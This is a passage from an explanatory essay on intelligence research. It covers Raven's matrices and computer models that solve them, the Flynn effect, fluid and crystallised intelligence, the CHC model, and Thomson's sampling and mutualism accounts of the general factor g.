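To find out, Carpenter and colleagues had 12 university students talk aloud while solving 34 of the advanced problems, and recorded where they looked. Nearly all the problems turned out to combine rules of five types:

| Rule | What happens along a row |
|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature stays the same, although it may differ in the next row |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A quantity goes up or down in steps, such as one, two, three squares |
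| Figure addition or subtraction | The first two cells combine to make the third, or one is taken away from the other |
| Distribution of three values | Three values, such as diamond, square and triangle, appear once each |
| Distribution of two values | A feature appears in two of the cells and is absent from the third |

The students got 6% of the problems wrong when the only rule was a progression, 17% when it was a single addition or subtraction, and 29% when it was a single distribution of three values. The error rate rose to 66% when a problem had three distributions of three values. The number of rules in a problem, not counting constant rules, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates.

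The students worked on one rule at a time. In problems with two rules, they stated the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later. In problems with three rules, the gaps were close to 24 seconds. The extra features made each rule harder to find, partly because the solver first has to decide which elements belong together. In one problem, every row contains rectangles, curves and straight lines, but grouping the elements by shape, as is natural, reveals no rule. The solver has to compare all the horizontal elements with one another instead, then all the vertical ones.

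The researchers then wrote two computer programs that solve the problems in a similar way. Both consist of if–then rules that act on the contents of a working memory. Neither program can process images, so the researchers typed in a description of each cell.

The first program, FAIRAVEN, compares neighbouring cells in the first row, notes similarities and differences, and checks whether the pattern matches one of its four rule types. It does the same for the second row, puts the rules into a general form, applies them to the third row and looks for the resulting answer among the options. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. It failed when a problem needed the distribution of two values, because it has to match every figure with another and cannot treat an absence as a value. It also could not backtrack after grouping the wrong figures together. When several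 rules emerged at once, it tried to check them all together and could not keep track of them.

BETTERAVEN, the second program, can match a figure with nothing, and it includes the fifth rule. It also has a goal monitor, a set of 15 if–then rules. The monitor breaks the task into subgoals, records which ones are met, makes the program work on one rule at a time and backs up after a wrong guess. BETTERAVEN solved 32 problems, about as many as the best student.

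Carpenter and colleagues disabled parts of BETTERAVEN to see which improvements mattered. Without the distribution of two values rule, it solved nine fewer problems and fell back to FAIRAVEN's level. In other versions, they limited the number of rules it could hold before it began to lose its goals. It solved four fewer problems with a limit of five rules, eight fewer with a limit of four, and eleven fewer with a limit of three. They concluded that people differ on the test mainly in how well they find abstract relations and how well they manage a set of goals in memory.

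A separate experiment supports the claim about goals. The researchers taught 45 students a fixed strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The strategy leaves little to discover but requires the player to remember a growing list of subgoals. Errors on the puzzle correlated 0.77 with errors on the matrices, close to the correlation between two sittings of the matrices. Among the 34 students with matrix scores of at least 20, the correlation was 0.57.

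This account goes well beyond Spearman's laws, which did not specify when eduction succeeds or fails. But the researchers designed the programs around the behaviour of the same 12 students whose scores the programs reproduce, so some of the agreement was built in. The disabling experiments also cannot fully separate the two sources of difficulty, because the distribution-of-two-values rule occurs mostly in problems with several rules. Finally, the designers gave BETTERAVEN the rules it recognises, whereas a person has to come up with them. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this last limit but point out that every student could describe most of the rule types in easier problems.

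The account may also not hold for everyone. Low scorers more often start from the answer options and eliminate them. Among 425 US Navy recruits, the matrix scores of the weaker half correlated only 0.08 with a broad aptitude battery. When researchers presented the problems in a training programme that discouraged such shortcuts, the correlation rose to 0.43 in the weaker half and did not change in the stronger half. For some people, then, an ordinary matrix score is a poor measure of reasoning.

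### How far the two abilities come apart

According to the younger Raven, scores on the matrices and the vocabulary scale correlate at about 0.5 among people of the same age. A single factor on which both tests had loadings of 0.7 would produce a correlation of 0.49 by the product rule, so this result doesn't show that there are two abilities. Evidence for two abilities has to come from things that affect one score and not the other.

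Social background is one candidate, but the difference is modest. In the 1979 British standardisation, the father's occupation accounted for 9% of the variance in children's matrix scores after allowing for age, and 16% for vocabulary. Age makes a much larger difference. These are the median scores from a 1992 study of adults in Dumfries, Scotland:

| Age | Advanced matrices (out of 36) | Vocabulary (out of 88) |
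|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 53 |
| 30 | 22 | 57 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 18 | 62 |
| 60 | 16 | 64 |
| 70 | 13 | 63 |

When people of different ages are compared at the same time, eductive ability appears to decline from about 40, while vocabulary appears to grow into the sixties. These age groups also differ in year of birth, as a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old did in 1992. People born in 1922 scored about the same on the standard matrices at 70 as a sample of their generation had at about 20. The younger Raven takes this to mean that the apparent decline is a difference between generations.

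That conclusion may be too strong. The people in Dumfries completed the test at home in their own time, and the frailest of their generation had died or were less likely to take part. Either could have hidden a real decline. The vocabulary figures are easier to interpret. Scores at a given age had changed little since the 1940s, so older people's higher scores probably reflect words they learned as adults.

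### The rise in matrix scores

Scores differ greatly between generations. In 1962 the median 20-year-old solved 9 of the 36 advanced problems, and only the top tenth solved 21 or more. In 1992 the median was 22. On the standard form, a score in the top 5% for 50-year-olds by 1940s norms would have been at the 25th percentile in 1992.

A rise in test scores over generations is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. In Britain, vocabulary scores did not keep pace with matrix scores. Among 15-year-olds, the median on the written Mill Hill vocabulary test went from 40 in 1943 to 41 in 1979, and the best scores fell. In Belgium, military conscripts' matrix scores rose steadily between 1958 and 1967, while their vocabulary scores changed little.

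The contrast is smaller in the data as a whole. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, which combines 271 samples totalling almost four million people from 31 countries, estimates that scores rose by 4.1 IQ points a decade on tests of fluid intelligence, the category closest to eductive ability, and by 2.1 on tests of crystallised intelligence. In German-speaking countries there may be no contrast. Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann (2010), in *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, found that crystallised scores there rose by about 3.5 points a decade between 1971 and 2007, as fast as fluid scores typically do, although many of their samples were small and unrepresentative.

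The rise has also slowed in recent decades, and in some places it has reversed. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report a fall in figural reasoning.

Nobody has a satisfactory explanation for the rise. Flynn calculated that longer education could account for only one point of a 20-point gain among servicemen. Familiarity with icons and computer games is an unlikely cause, because scores on verbal reasoning tests rose as well. The younger Raven suspected better nutrition and hygiene but thought the evidence uncertain. The cause must be largely environmental, because genes do not change that much in a generation or two. This is surprising, since the elder Raven recommended the test in 1940 as a way to estimate "innate eductive ability".

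### Whether a matrix score is a measure of *g*

Psychologists have often treated the matrices as the best single test of *g*, and there are good reasons to consider them central. Researchers mapped a set of tests taken by 241 high school students, placing highly correlated tests close together. The matrices and other complex reasoning tests fell in the middle, and simpler tests lay further out in verbal, numerical and spatial clusters.

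*Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015) sets three conditions for a pure measure of *g*. The matrices would need to load extremely highly on *g*, share nothing beyond *g* with any narrower group of tests, and have almost no specific factor of their own. The paper describes the factor-analytic evidence on these conditions as very mixed and rejects the claim that the matrices are a pure measure.

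The generational rise in scores causes a further problem. If only *g* had risen, scores on every test should have risen in proportion to the test's loading. In the four-test example at the start, vocabulary loads 0.80 and matrix puzzles 0.60, so a gain of one standard deviation in *g* would raise vocabulary scores by 0.80 standard deviations and matrix scores by 0.60. Worldwide, fluid tests gained twice as much as crystallised ones, so a rise in *g* alone would explain the gains only if fluid tests had loadings twice as high. That is hard to believe, since the Mill Hill vocabulary scale correlates 0.8 to 0.9 with full-length intelligence tests.

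*To g or Not to g?* made this comparison for the subtests of three versions of a Wechsler intelligence test, using data on 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999. The gains were not strictly proportional to the loadings, since scores on non-verbal subtests rose more than their loadings predicted and scores on verbal subtests rose less. But a comparison by generation, instead of by test version, showed slightly larger gains for verbal IQ than for non-verbal IQ.

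Much of the rise in matrix scores is therefore probably not a rise in *g*. Some of it could be, and the rest would come from skills specific to this kind of puzzle. If the whole rise were in *g*, the ordinary 20-year-old of 1992 would have been more intelligent than nine out of ten people that age in 1962.

The matrices can still measure *g* within a generation. A uniform rise in scores leaves correlations unchanged, so a test can rank people of the same age well and still mislead about how they differ from their grandparents. Comparing generations requires measurement invariance between them.

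The evidence on that is divided. The younger Raven reports that the curves showing how success on each problem depends on ability looked remarkably similar in 1938 and 1979. The problems also ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty for children from different social classes, with correlations of 0.95 or higher. The second comparison is weak evidence, because if one group had learned a trick that helped equally on every problem, it would still find the same ones hardest.

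A more demanding test is to examine how people arrive at their answers. In one comparison, people born around 1940 had worked out more of the rules than people born around 1990 with the same total score, so equal scores did not mean equal reasoning. Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, extended the theory behind this finding to tests in which people continue a series of letters or words. Using data that separate the effect of generation from that of age, they again found that invariance did not hold.

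### Whether vocabulary needs eduction

The Mill Hill vocabulary scale, Raven's measure of reproductive ability, may partly measure eduction as well. People usually learn a word by meeting it several times and working out its meaning from the surrounding sentences, rather than from a definition. This is a form of eduction, so a vocabulary score would partly reflect eduction that took place years earlier.

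Vocabulary's correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with full-length intelligence tests supports the objection. A test of recall alone would be unlikely to correlate so strongly with tests that include reasoning, although those tests usually contain verbal subtests too, which raises the correlation. The objection also fits the results for age. Someone who worked out a word's meaning at 12 only has to remember it at 70, so vocabulary scores can correlate with matrix scores among people of the same age and still remain high in older age groups, whose matrix scores are low.

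The British generational figures are harder to reconcile with it. If people born later were better at eduction in general, they should have worked out the meanings of more words, but their vocabulary scores were hardly higher. Perhaps the gains on matrices do not extend to the eduction people use to learn words. Or something else may have held vocabulary scores down, such as a decline in reading or the gradual disappearance of words that were common when Raven drew up his list. This difficulty doesn't arise in the German-speaking countries, where both kinds of score rose.

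On balance, the objection weakens the labels more than the tests. The matrices require the test taker to work out a problem on the spot, at least if it is unfamiliar. The vocabulary scale shows what a person already knows, and a correct definition looks the same whether the person inferred the word's meaning or memorised it.

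## Fluid and crystallised intelligence, from 1941

Vocabulary and reasoning can differ much more sharply after brain surgery than they did in Raven's clinic cases. Between 1937 and 1939 the psychologist Donald Hebb tested people in Montreal who had had part of the brain removed to treat epilepsy. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes one of them, R.M., who had lost his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30 he scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on verbal tests and below average on nonverbal tests, one of which he failed completely. Hebb remarked that R.M.'s Stanford–Binet result and conversation might easily have convinced people that his intelligence was unimpaired.

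Another patient, K.M., lost both frontal lobes, and his IQ rose from 83 before the operation to 94 afterwards. Hebb and the surgeon, Wilder Penfield, believed such a large loss must do harm, so they suspected the tests were missing something. By 1940 Hebb considered a single score useless for such patients, because one person could have the vocabulary of a superior adult and a seven-year-old's memory for designs, and an average would hide the damage.

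Hebb also compared brain injuries at different ages. Damage around birth lowered verbal and non-verbal abilities alike. Damage in adulthood usually left vocabulary high and other abilities low, although verbal scores fell further than the rest if the patient lost the use of language. Apparently a child needs an intact brain to build a vocabulary, but an adult can keep one even after losing a good deal of brain tissue.

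He therefore proposed that intellectual development involves two things. Intelligence A is direct intellectual power, which comes from the maturing of the nervous system, peaks around the start of adolescence and then slowly declines. Intelligence B is the lasting effect of using that power, including "a store of solutions, so to speak, for common problems". An adult can thus remain intelligent while intelligence A declines.

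### Who deserves the credit

Raymond Cattell, whom Spearman had mentored, had been trying to develop a test of *g* that did not depend on a person's culture or schooling, and he had published nothing about brain injury. In September 1941 he and Hebb both spoke at a meeting of the American Psychological Association in Evanston, Illinois, and they had discussed Hebb's ideas over dinner the evening before.

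On 22 September Cattell sent Hebb two pages, for a paper he was writing, on a theory of "fluid" and "crystallized" ability that he said had "developed partly as a result of our talk". Hebb replied the next day that it duplicated his own hypothesis in different words. Hebb's head of department, George Humphrey, warned Cattell that publishing it without credit would harm his reputation. Cattell told Humphrey that he had two-thirds of the picture before Hebb's evidence completed it. After reading Hebb's manuscripts, he conceded on 8 October that Hebb had explicitly stated about two-thirds of the theory. Cattell's 1943 paper acknowledges this.

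Later in life, Cattell said he had reached the theory independently, through factor analysis, but the record does not support this. Although he dated the theory to 1940, John Carroll, who later reanalysed much of the research on human abilities, found no trace of it in Cattell's publications before 1943. Cattell first tested it with factor analysis in 1963.

Brown concludes that the theory was Hebb's idea under new names and should be called the Hebb–Cattell theory. The letters support the joint name better than the claim that Cattell only renamed Hebb's idea. Hebb wrote that he could not reconcile *g* with his clinical data or with the effects of age until he talked to Cattell. Cattell reconciled them by identifying the fluid factor with *g* in children. His version was also easier to test. Cattell's student John Horn pointed out that Hebb's intelligence A was a physiological potential that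 no test could measure, whereas fluid ability was something people show on particular tests.

### Cattell's definitions

Cattell defined fluid ability in Spearman's vocabulary, as a general ability to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", where fundaments are the things being related. Crystallised ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". People form these habits by using fluid ability but no longer need insight to apply them. In his first letter to Hebb, Cattell compared crystallised ability to dead coral, whose outline shows how far the living organism once reached.

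Novelty has since become part of the definition of fluid intelligence (Gf), although Cattell also allowed for relations between old things. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, limit Gf to problems that people cannot solve with previously acquired knowledge, and describe crystallised intelligence (Gc) as the ability to understand and use knowledge that a culture values. Research on ageing often uses "fluid" more broadly. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, for example, includes speed and memory under the term.

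Horn illustrated the distinction with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear a shoe. Half of the others are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can call the number of one-legged patients *x* and write

*x* + ½(100 − *x*) × 2 = 100

A child who knows no algebra might reason that if half of the two-legged patients are barefoot, the two-legged patients average one shoe each. The one-legged patients also wear one each, so there must be 100 shoes. The algebra draws mainly on Gc, while the child's argument draws mainly on Gf. A test that records only the answer doesn't show which method was used.

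### Growth and decline over the lifespan

Cattell expected fluid ability to rise until adolescence and then slowly decline. He expected crystallised ability to last longer and to account for an adult's best performances. The same overall score could therefore reflect mostly fluid ability in a child and mostly crystallised ability in an older adult.

Comparisons of people of different ages broadly support him, although the peak comes later than he thought. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019) put the correlation between adult age and abstract reasoning at about −0.4 to −0.6 in such studies. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* (Kaufman, 2021) reviews results from the Wechsler adult scales. After adjustment for education, scores on the non-verbal half of the test peak in the late 20s and fall by about five IQ points a decade from the mid-40s. Verbal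 scores rise until about 60.

As with the data from Dumfries, differences between generations could explain part of this pattern. Testing the same people repeatedly avoids comparing generations, but low scorers tend to drop out and the rest improve with practice. A compromise is to test new samples of people born in the same years. Americans born between 1966 and 1970, for instance, were about 27 when the publishers of one Wechsler test collected norms in 1995, and about 39 when they collected norms for the next edition in 2007.

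Non-verbal scores still fell in studies of this design. Four groups born between 1904 and 1933 each lost about 1.5 standard deviations, or 22 IQ points, between 1953 and 1995. The calculation requires adjustments for changes in the test and in the culture, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, the younger Raven attributed the whole age difference to differences between generations, which is hard to reconcile with a decline this large and consistent.

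Crystallised ability also declines eventually. From 1995 to 2007, groups initially aged about 60 to 77 lost 0.39 standard deviations on the verbal index and 0.52 on the index that combines fluid reasoning with visual-spatial ability. The two abilities therefore change differently with age until about 60, and more similarly afterwards.

In *A strong dependency between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities*, Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022) used two large longitudinal studies and found that adults who lost more fluid ability tended to gain less crystallised ability, or even to lose some. This would be expected if people need fluid ability to keep learning, but a general deterioration of the brain could also explain it.

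### Investment theory

Cattell later developed the link between the two abilities into investment theory, in which people invest their fluid ability in learning, and what they learn becomes crystallised ability. Ganzach (2021), in *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, quotes his summary, in which this year's crystallised ability is "a function of last year's fluid ability level" and of last year's interest in school work and abstract problems. The theory explains why Gf and Gc correlate. It also explains why the correlation isn't perfect, since people differ in their interests and opportunities to learn.

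A correlation between Gf and Gc at one point in time is poor evidence for the theory, because a common cause or an effect of Gc on Gf would produce one too. Researchers therefore test people twice and ask whether initial Gf predicts the gain in Gc among people who started with the same Gc:

gain in Gc = β × (initial Gc) + γ × (initial Gf)

Here β shows how the gain depends on the starting level of Gc itself. Investment theory requires γ to be positive.

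Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight longitudinal studies of young people. Most of the studies that tested this link found it was positive, but one found it was negative. The evidence for the theory's predictions as a whole, including those about interest, was largely inconclusive. They also followed 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 for a year and found that initial Gf did not significantly predict gains in Gc. A study of this size would miss a correlation of 0.1 about half the time, so the result is evidence against a large effect but not a small one.

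Larger samples support the theory. Brandt and Lechner (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling*, followed 3,778 German pupils from grade 4 to grade 7 and another 4,942 from grade 7 to grade 9. All had taken a short matrix test two years before the first attainment tests. Matrix scores were the most consistent predictor of gains in reading and mathematics, after adjusting for sex, parents' occupation and type of school. But reading and mathematics tests require reasoning as well as knowledge, so part of the gain may have been in Gf itself.

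Crystallised intelligence may also influence fluid intelligence. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, gave a vocabulary test and a matrix test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with higher matrix scores gained more in vocabulary, as investment theory predicts, with a standardised effect of 0.14. People with larger vocabularies also gained more on the matrices, with an effect of 0.20. A model with both effects fitted the data much better than one with only the effect that Cattell proposed.

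Measurement error could account for much of this. If bad luck lowers someone's first vocabulary score, the score will probably rise at the second test. A matrix score that is high relative to the vocabulary score is a sign of such bad luck, so matrix scores will predict gains in vocabulary even if reasoning contributes nothing to learning words. Vocabulary will predict gains on the matrices for the same reason. If each test has a reliability of 0.9, the two correlate at 0.5 and nobody's ability changes, the formula yields a standardised effect of about 0.15 in both directions. Kievit and colleagues had only one test of each ability, so they could not separate this error from real growth.

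Evidence about interest is mixed as well. If fluid ability does little for people who don't apply it, it should matter more for those who are keen to learn. About half of the results Ganzach collected showed this pattern, and the rest showed no interaction or the opposite pattern. In his own analysis of more than 11,000 young Americans, he had to use two speed tests in place of a test of reasoning, and he measured speed and knowledge at the same time. The two were more closely related among those with more educated parents or higher educational aspirations, but only in some areas of knowledge.

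Fluid ability probably helps people acquire knowledge, at least at school, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason some people know more than others.

### From two abilities to the CHC model

In 1963 Cattell gave 277 children in grades 7 and 8 conventional intelligence tests and tests designed to depend little on culture. He found two general factors, which he identified as Gc (for the conventional tests) and Gf (for the others). Horn eventually extended the list to eight to ten broad abilities, including short-term memory, visual-spatial processing and processing speed. The non-verbal half of a Wechsler test mixes reasoning with speed and spatial ability, which don't all change in the same way with age.

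John Carroll reached a similar list in a different way. In a 1993 book, he reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the resulting factors in three layers, which he called strata. *Giftedness* counts over 70 narrow abilities in the bottom layer and eight broad ones, including Gf and Gc, in the middle. Carroll put *g* at the top.

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, explains how this became the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model. In 1999 the test developer Richard Woodcock persuaded Horn and Carroll to accept a common label, mainly because people working on two test batteries needed a shared vocabulary. Horn and Carroll later regretted the impression that they had agreed on a single theory. McGrew, who worked with both, recommends the plural "CHC theories". The model became the basis for most major individually administered intelligence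 tests, and AI researchers have since used it to define artificial general intelligence.

Critics object that the evidence is circular because Woodcock and his co-authors designed their tests around the theory, then used the results to confirm it. McGrew considers this objection out of date and cites an analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, that supported the model's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. The analysis weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, since developers who build their batteries around CHC will tend to choose tests that fit its categories.

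### Whether *g* stands above Gf and Gc

Carroll thought *g* might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently people process information. Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction. Cattell took a position between theirs, proposing several general capacities instead of a single *g*.

Data on Gf and Gc alone cannot show whether *g* exists or whether Gf is identical with it. Suppose the two correlate at 0.60. If *g* explains the whole correlation, their loadings on *g* must multiply to 0.60. Each might load about 0.77, or Gf might load 1, which would make it identical with *g*, and Gc 0.60. Both versions fit perfectly, and so does a model with two correlated abilities and no *g*.

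More broad abilities are needed to compare these options. McGrew analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19. These are some of the loadings of the broad abilities on *g*:

| Broad ability | Loading on *g* |
|---|---|
| Gc: knowledge, mainly verbal | 0.89 |
| Reading and writing | 0.88 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.88 |
| Working memory | 0.85 |
| Gf: reasoning on novel problems | 0.83 |
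| Learning and retrieving new associations | 0.83 |

If Gf were the same thing as *g*, the other abilities would correlate with one another only because each correlates with Gf. The loadings imply that Gf correlates 0.74 with Gc and 0.71 with working memory, so Gc and working memory should correlate at 0.74 × 0.71, or about 0.52, but the loadings imply 0.76. So Gf was clearly distinct from *g* in this sample.

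Other studies have found that Gf and *g* are almost identical, and investment theory may explain why. If people use Gf in every kind of learning, differences in Gf will affect every ability, and psychologists recognise *g* by this broad effect. The explanation holds only if people have had similar opportunities to learn. Someone who grew up speaking another language may reason very well and still do badly on a vocabulary test. Kvist and Gustafsson (2008), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, tested this idea with people from different cultural backgrounds. Gf coincided with *g* within groups whose members had similar learning experiences, but not when the groups were combined.

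According to the blog post *Does Gf=g?* (2008), they suggested that Carroll had failed to find that Gf and *g* were identical because his American sample was too mixed. This may be right, but to test it, researchers would need to measure differences in learning opportunities before the analysis. Otherwise they could explain away any sample in which Gf and *g* differ by calling it mixed.

*The issue of power in the identification of "g" with lower-order factors* (2010) suggests that results may be inconsistent partly because some studies were too small to have the statistical power to distinguish two highly correlated factors. Failing to find a difference between Gf and *g* does not show that they are the same.

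In many CHC analyses Gf is the broad ability closest to *g*, yet the single tests with the highest loadings on *g* are tests of Gc, such as vocabulary. Those who equate Gf with *g* argue that this is because people acquire vocabulary by investing Gf. *More than just 1 g*, published in 2026, considers the evidence for investment weak and proposes that each test of Gf captures only a small part of it. Much of what a matrix test measures is specific to matrices, so several different reasoning tests together can measure *g* well even if no single one does. This would explain why Raven's matrices are not a pure measure of *g*, however closely Gf is related to it.

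*Overemphasized "g"* reports another of Horn's arguments, based on investment theory. If interests and beliefs about oneself help turn Gf into Gc, then Gc must contain something that is neither Gf nor *g*. That is a good reason to keep Gc separate, but it does not rule out a *g* that influences both. Horn also objected that *g* is a mixture whose composition depends on the tests in the battery.

Carroll and McGrew each found a strong general factor and took it as evidence against Horn. But Horn's model includes substantial correlations between the broad abilities, and a strong general factor summarises such correlations. Horn and Carroll disagreed about what causes them. Carroll admitted that *g* might be a "mathematical artifact".

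### Eductive and fluid, reproductive and crystallised

Many psychologists treat eductive ability as another name for Gf and reproductive ability as another name for Gc. There are good reasons to do so. Cattell's definition of fluid ability is close to Spearman's eduction of relations, researchers regularly use Raven's matrices to measure Gf, and vocabulary serves as a measure of both reproductive ability and Gc. The terms still classify some tasks differently:

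| Task | In Spearman's and Raven's terms | In CHC terms |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar matrix problem | Eductive | Gf |
| A matrix problem solved by a practised method | Largely eductive | Partly Gc |
| A verbal analogy | Eductive | Gf and Gc |
| The meaning of a word learned years ago | Reproductive | Gc |
| A list of names learned a few minutes ago | Reproductive | Learning and retrieval |

Someone who has practised matrices still has to work out the missing piece from the relations in the pattern, which makes the task eductive. But if they apply a familiar method without needing fresh insight, they are using what Cattell called a crystallised habit. Hebb distinguished the capacity to develop new patterns of response from the use of patterns a person already has, and he was explicit that this was not a contrast between intelligence and knowledge. A learned method of reasoning therefore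 falls under B or Gc, although it is much more than recall.

Verbal analogies were Spearman's standard example of eduction, but solving them also requires knowing the words. In Carroll's last published analysis, which separated *g* from the broad abilities, a test of verbal analogies loaded 0.16 on Gc and 0.05 on Gf. Unlike Gc, reproductive ability includes recalling something just learned, which CHC assigns to a separate memory factor.

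These differences arise because eduction and reproduction are mental activities, which one person can perform on a single problem, while Gf and Gc are factors that describe how people differ across many tests. A test can require eduction from everyone who takes it and still show differences mainly in Gc, if everyone can do the reasoning but only some know the words.

Cattell's theory of Gf and Gc also describes how the abilities develop, whereas Raven's distinction between eduction and reproduction does not imply that either ability declines first or produces the other. Cattell's investment theory claims that Gf produces Gc, and the argument that people learn words by inferring their meaning from context is a special case of that claim. The evidence against investment theory therefore counts against Cattell's account of where Gc comes from, but not against Raven's distinction.

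The younger Raven was still using "eductive" and "reproductive" in 2000. His generational explanation of the age differences also conflicts with Cattell's account of fluid ability. Psychologists who use the matrices as a test of Gf in practice treat eductive ability and Gf as the same thing, but this does not show that either Raven agreed.

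## Explaining the correlations without a general cause, 1916 to 2017

Horn and Carroll disagreed about why the broad abilities correlate, and the correlations could not settle the matter. Decades earlier, the British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown why by throwing dice. His *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916) described ten imaginary tests that had no general factor but still passed Spearman's check for one.

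### Thomson's dice

In Thomson's experiment, a test score is the total shown by a set of dice. Two tests correlate if some of the dice count towards both, and the correlation is

dice in common / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

One pair of tests had 20 and 21 dice, with 5 in common, which gives 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

Thomson used 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards several, but never more than five of the ten tests. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and he analysed the totals as if they were school marks. Four pairs of columns qualified for the column check that Spearman still used, and their average was 1.04, slightly above the value for a perfect hierarchy.

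Even a class much larger than 36 would not have exposed the trick. Thomson worked out the exact correlations that his design implied and compared them with those of a second design, in which 19 dice counted towards every test. The two sets differed by only 0.016 on average. He estimated that it would take a sample of more than a thousand people to tell which design had produced a given table.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that they were not random, but replied that Spearman's check could not distinguish such an arrangement from a general factor. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question". His work with dice gave no reason to expect the overlaps in a real mind to be arranged that way.

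### Random sampling

Thomson later got the same result without arranging the overlap between tests. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 independent elements, which he called bonds, and people differ equally widely in each. Every test draws on a random selection of bonds, and the score is their sum. If vocabulary uses 64% of the bonds and arithmetic 49%, then about 64% of arithmetic's 4,900 bonds, or 3,136, will also be among vocabulary's 6,400. The formula for the dice gives a correlation of 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

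For tests that use shares *p* and *q* of *N* elements, the expected correlation is

*Npq* / √(*Np* × *Nq*) = √(*pq*)

Adding matrix puzzles with a share of 0.36 and digit recall with a share of 0.25 gives these results:

| Pair of tests | √(*pq*) | One factor: product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, arithmetic | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary, matrix puzzles | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
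| Vocabulary, digit recall | √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic, matrix puzzles | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, digit recall | √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Matrix puzzles, digit recall | √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

These correlations are the same as those in the four-test example at the start, where a single factor produced them. Every tetrad difference is zero, and each test's loading is the square root of its share.

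In the sampling model, the sum of all 10,000 elements behaves like *g*. A test that uses a share *p* of the elements correlates √*p* with that sum, and this correlation is the test's loading. Two people can have the same sum but be strong in different elements, and nothing in the mind has to correspond to the sum. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, showed how to estimate a person's capacity from test scores on this basis. They found the sampling model and the general-factor model statistically indistinguishable, although the two imply very different things about how the brain works.

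*A Gaggle of g's* objects that Thomson assumed what he set out to explain, because if any element can help with any test, each one is already a small piece of general ability. The criticism is fair for the random version of his model but not for the dice version, where no die could count towards every test. Thomson never said what the elements were, and the essay also points out that adding them up is not enough. Hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so a theory has to explain how the mind coordinates its elements.

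Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three empirical objections to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although the theory predicts this only for complex ones. Some tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Finally, brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and leaves the others intact.

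The formula shows how serious the first and third objections are. A narrow test with a loading of 0.7 would have to use 49% of all the elements in the mind. If an injury destroyed every element that vocabulary uses and arithmetic does not, vocabulary would lose half its elements, matrix puzzles and digit recall would each lose about a third, and arithmetic would lose none. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, thought the theory was probably wrong because some abilities are independent in the brain.

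Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) reply that the findings behind these objections may not be robust. They also consider some sampling inevitable, because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing. That is a good argument for overlap as part of the explanation, but not for the purely random version. The random version also fails to produce the clusters of verbal, spatial and other tests found in real batteries unless the elements come in groups.

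### Mutualism

In sampling theory, the correlations would disappear if psychologists could measure each element separately. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that the abilities themselves become correlated as a child grows up. They compared the mind to a lake. Lakes with clear water may also have more kinds of fish and plants, and a factor analysis of many lakes could then yield a strong general factor. Ecologists would not look for a single quantity behind that factor, because the parts of a lake affect one another.

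Mental abilities might do the same. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop strategies, and good strategies make that memory more efficient. The model describes the growth of each process *x*ᵢ, such as memory or reasoning, with an equation from population biology:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first term is growth at a rate set by *a*ᵢ, which slows as the process approaches its limit *K*ᵢ. The second term adds the boost from every other process *j*, with strength *M*ᵢⱼ. The limits vary from person to person and are independent of one another, while the strengths in *M* are the same for everyone.

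Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and multiplying by *K*ᵢ leaves

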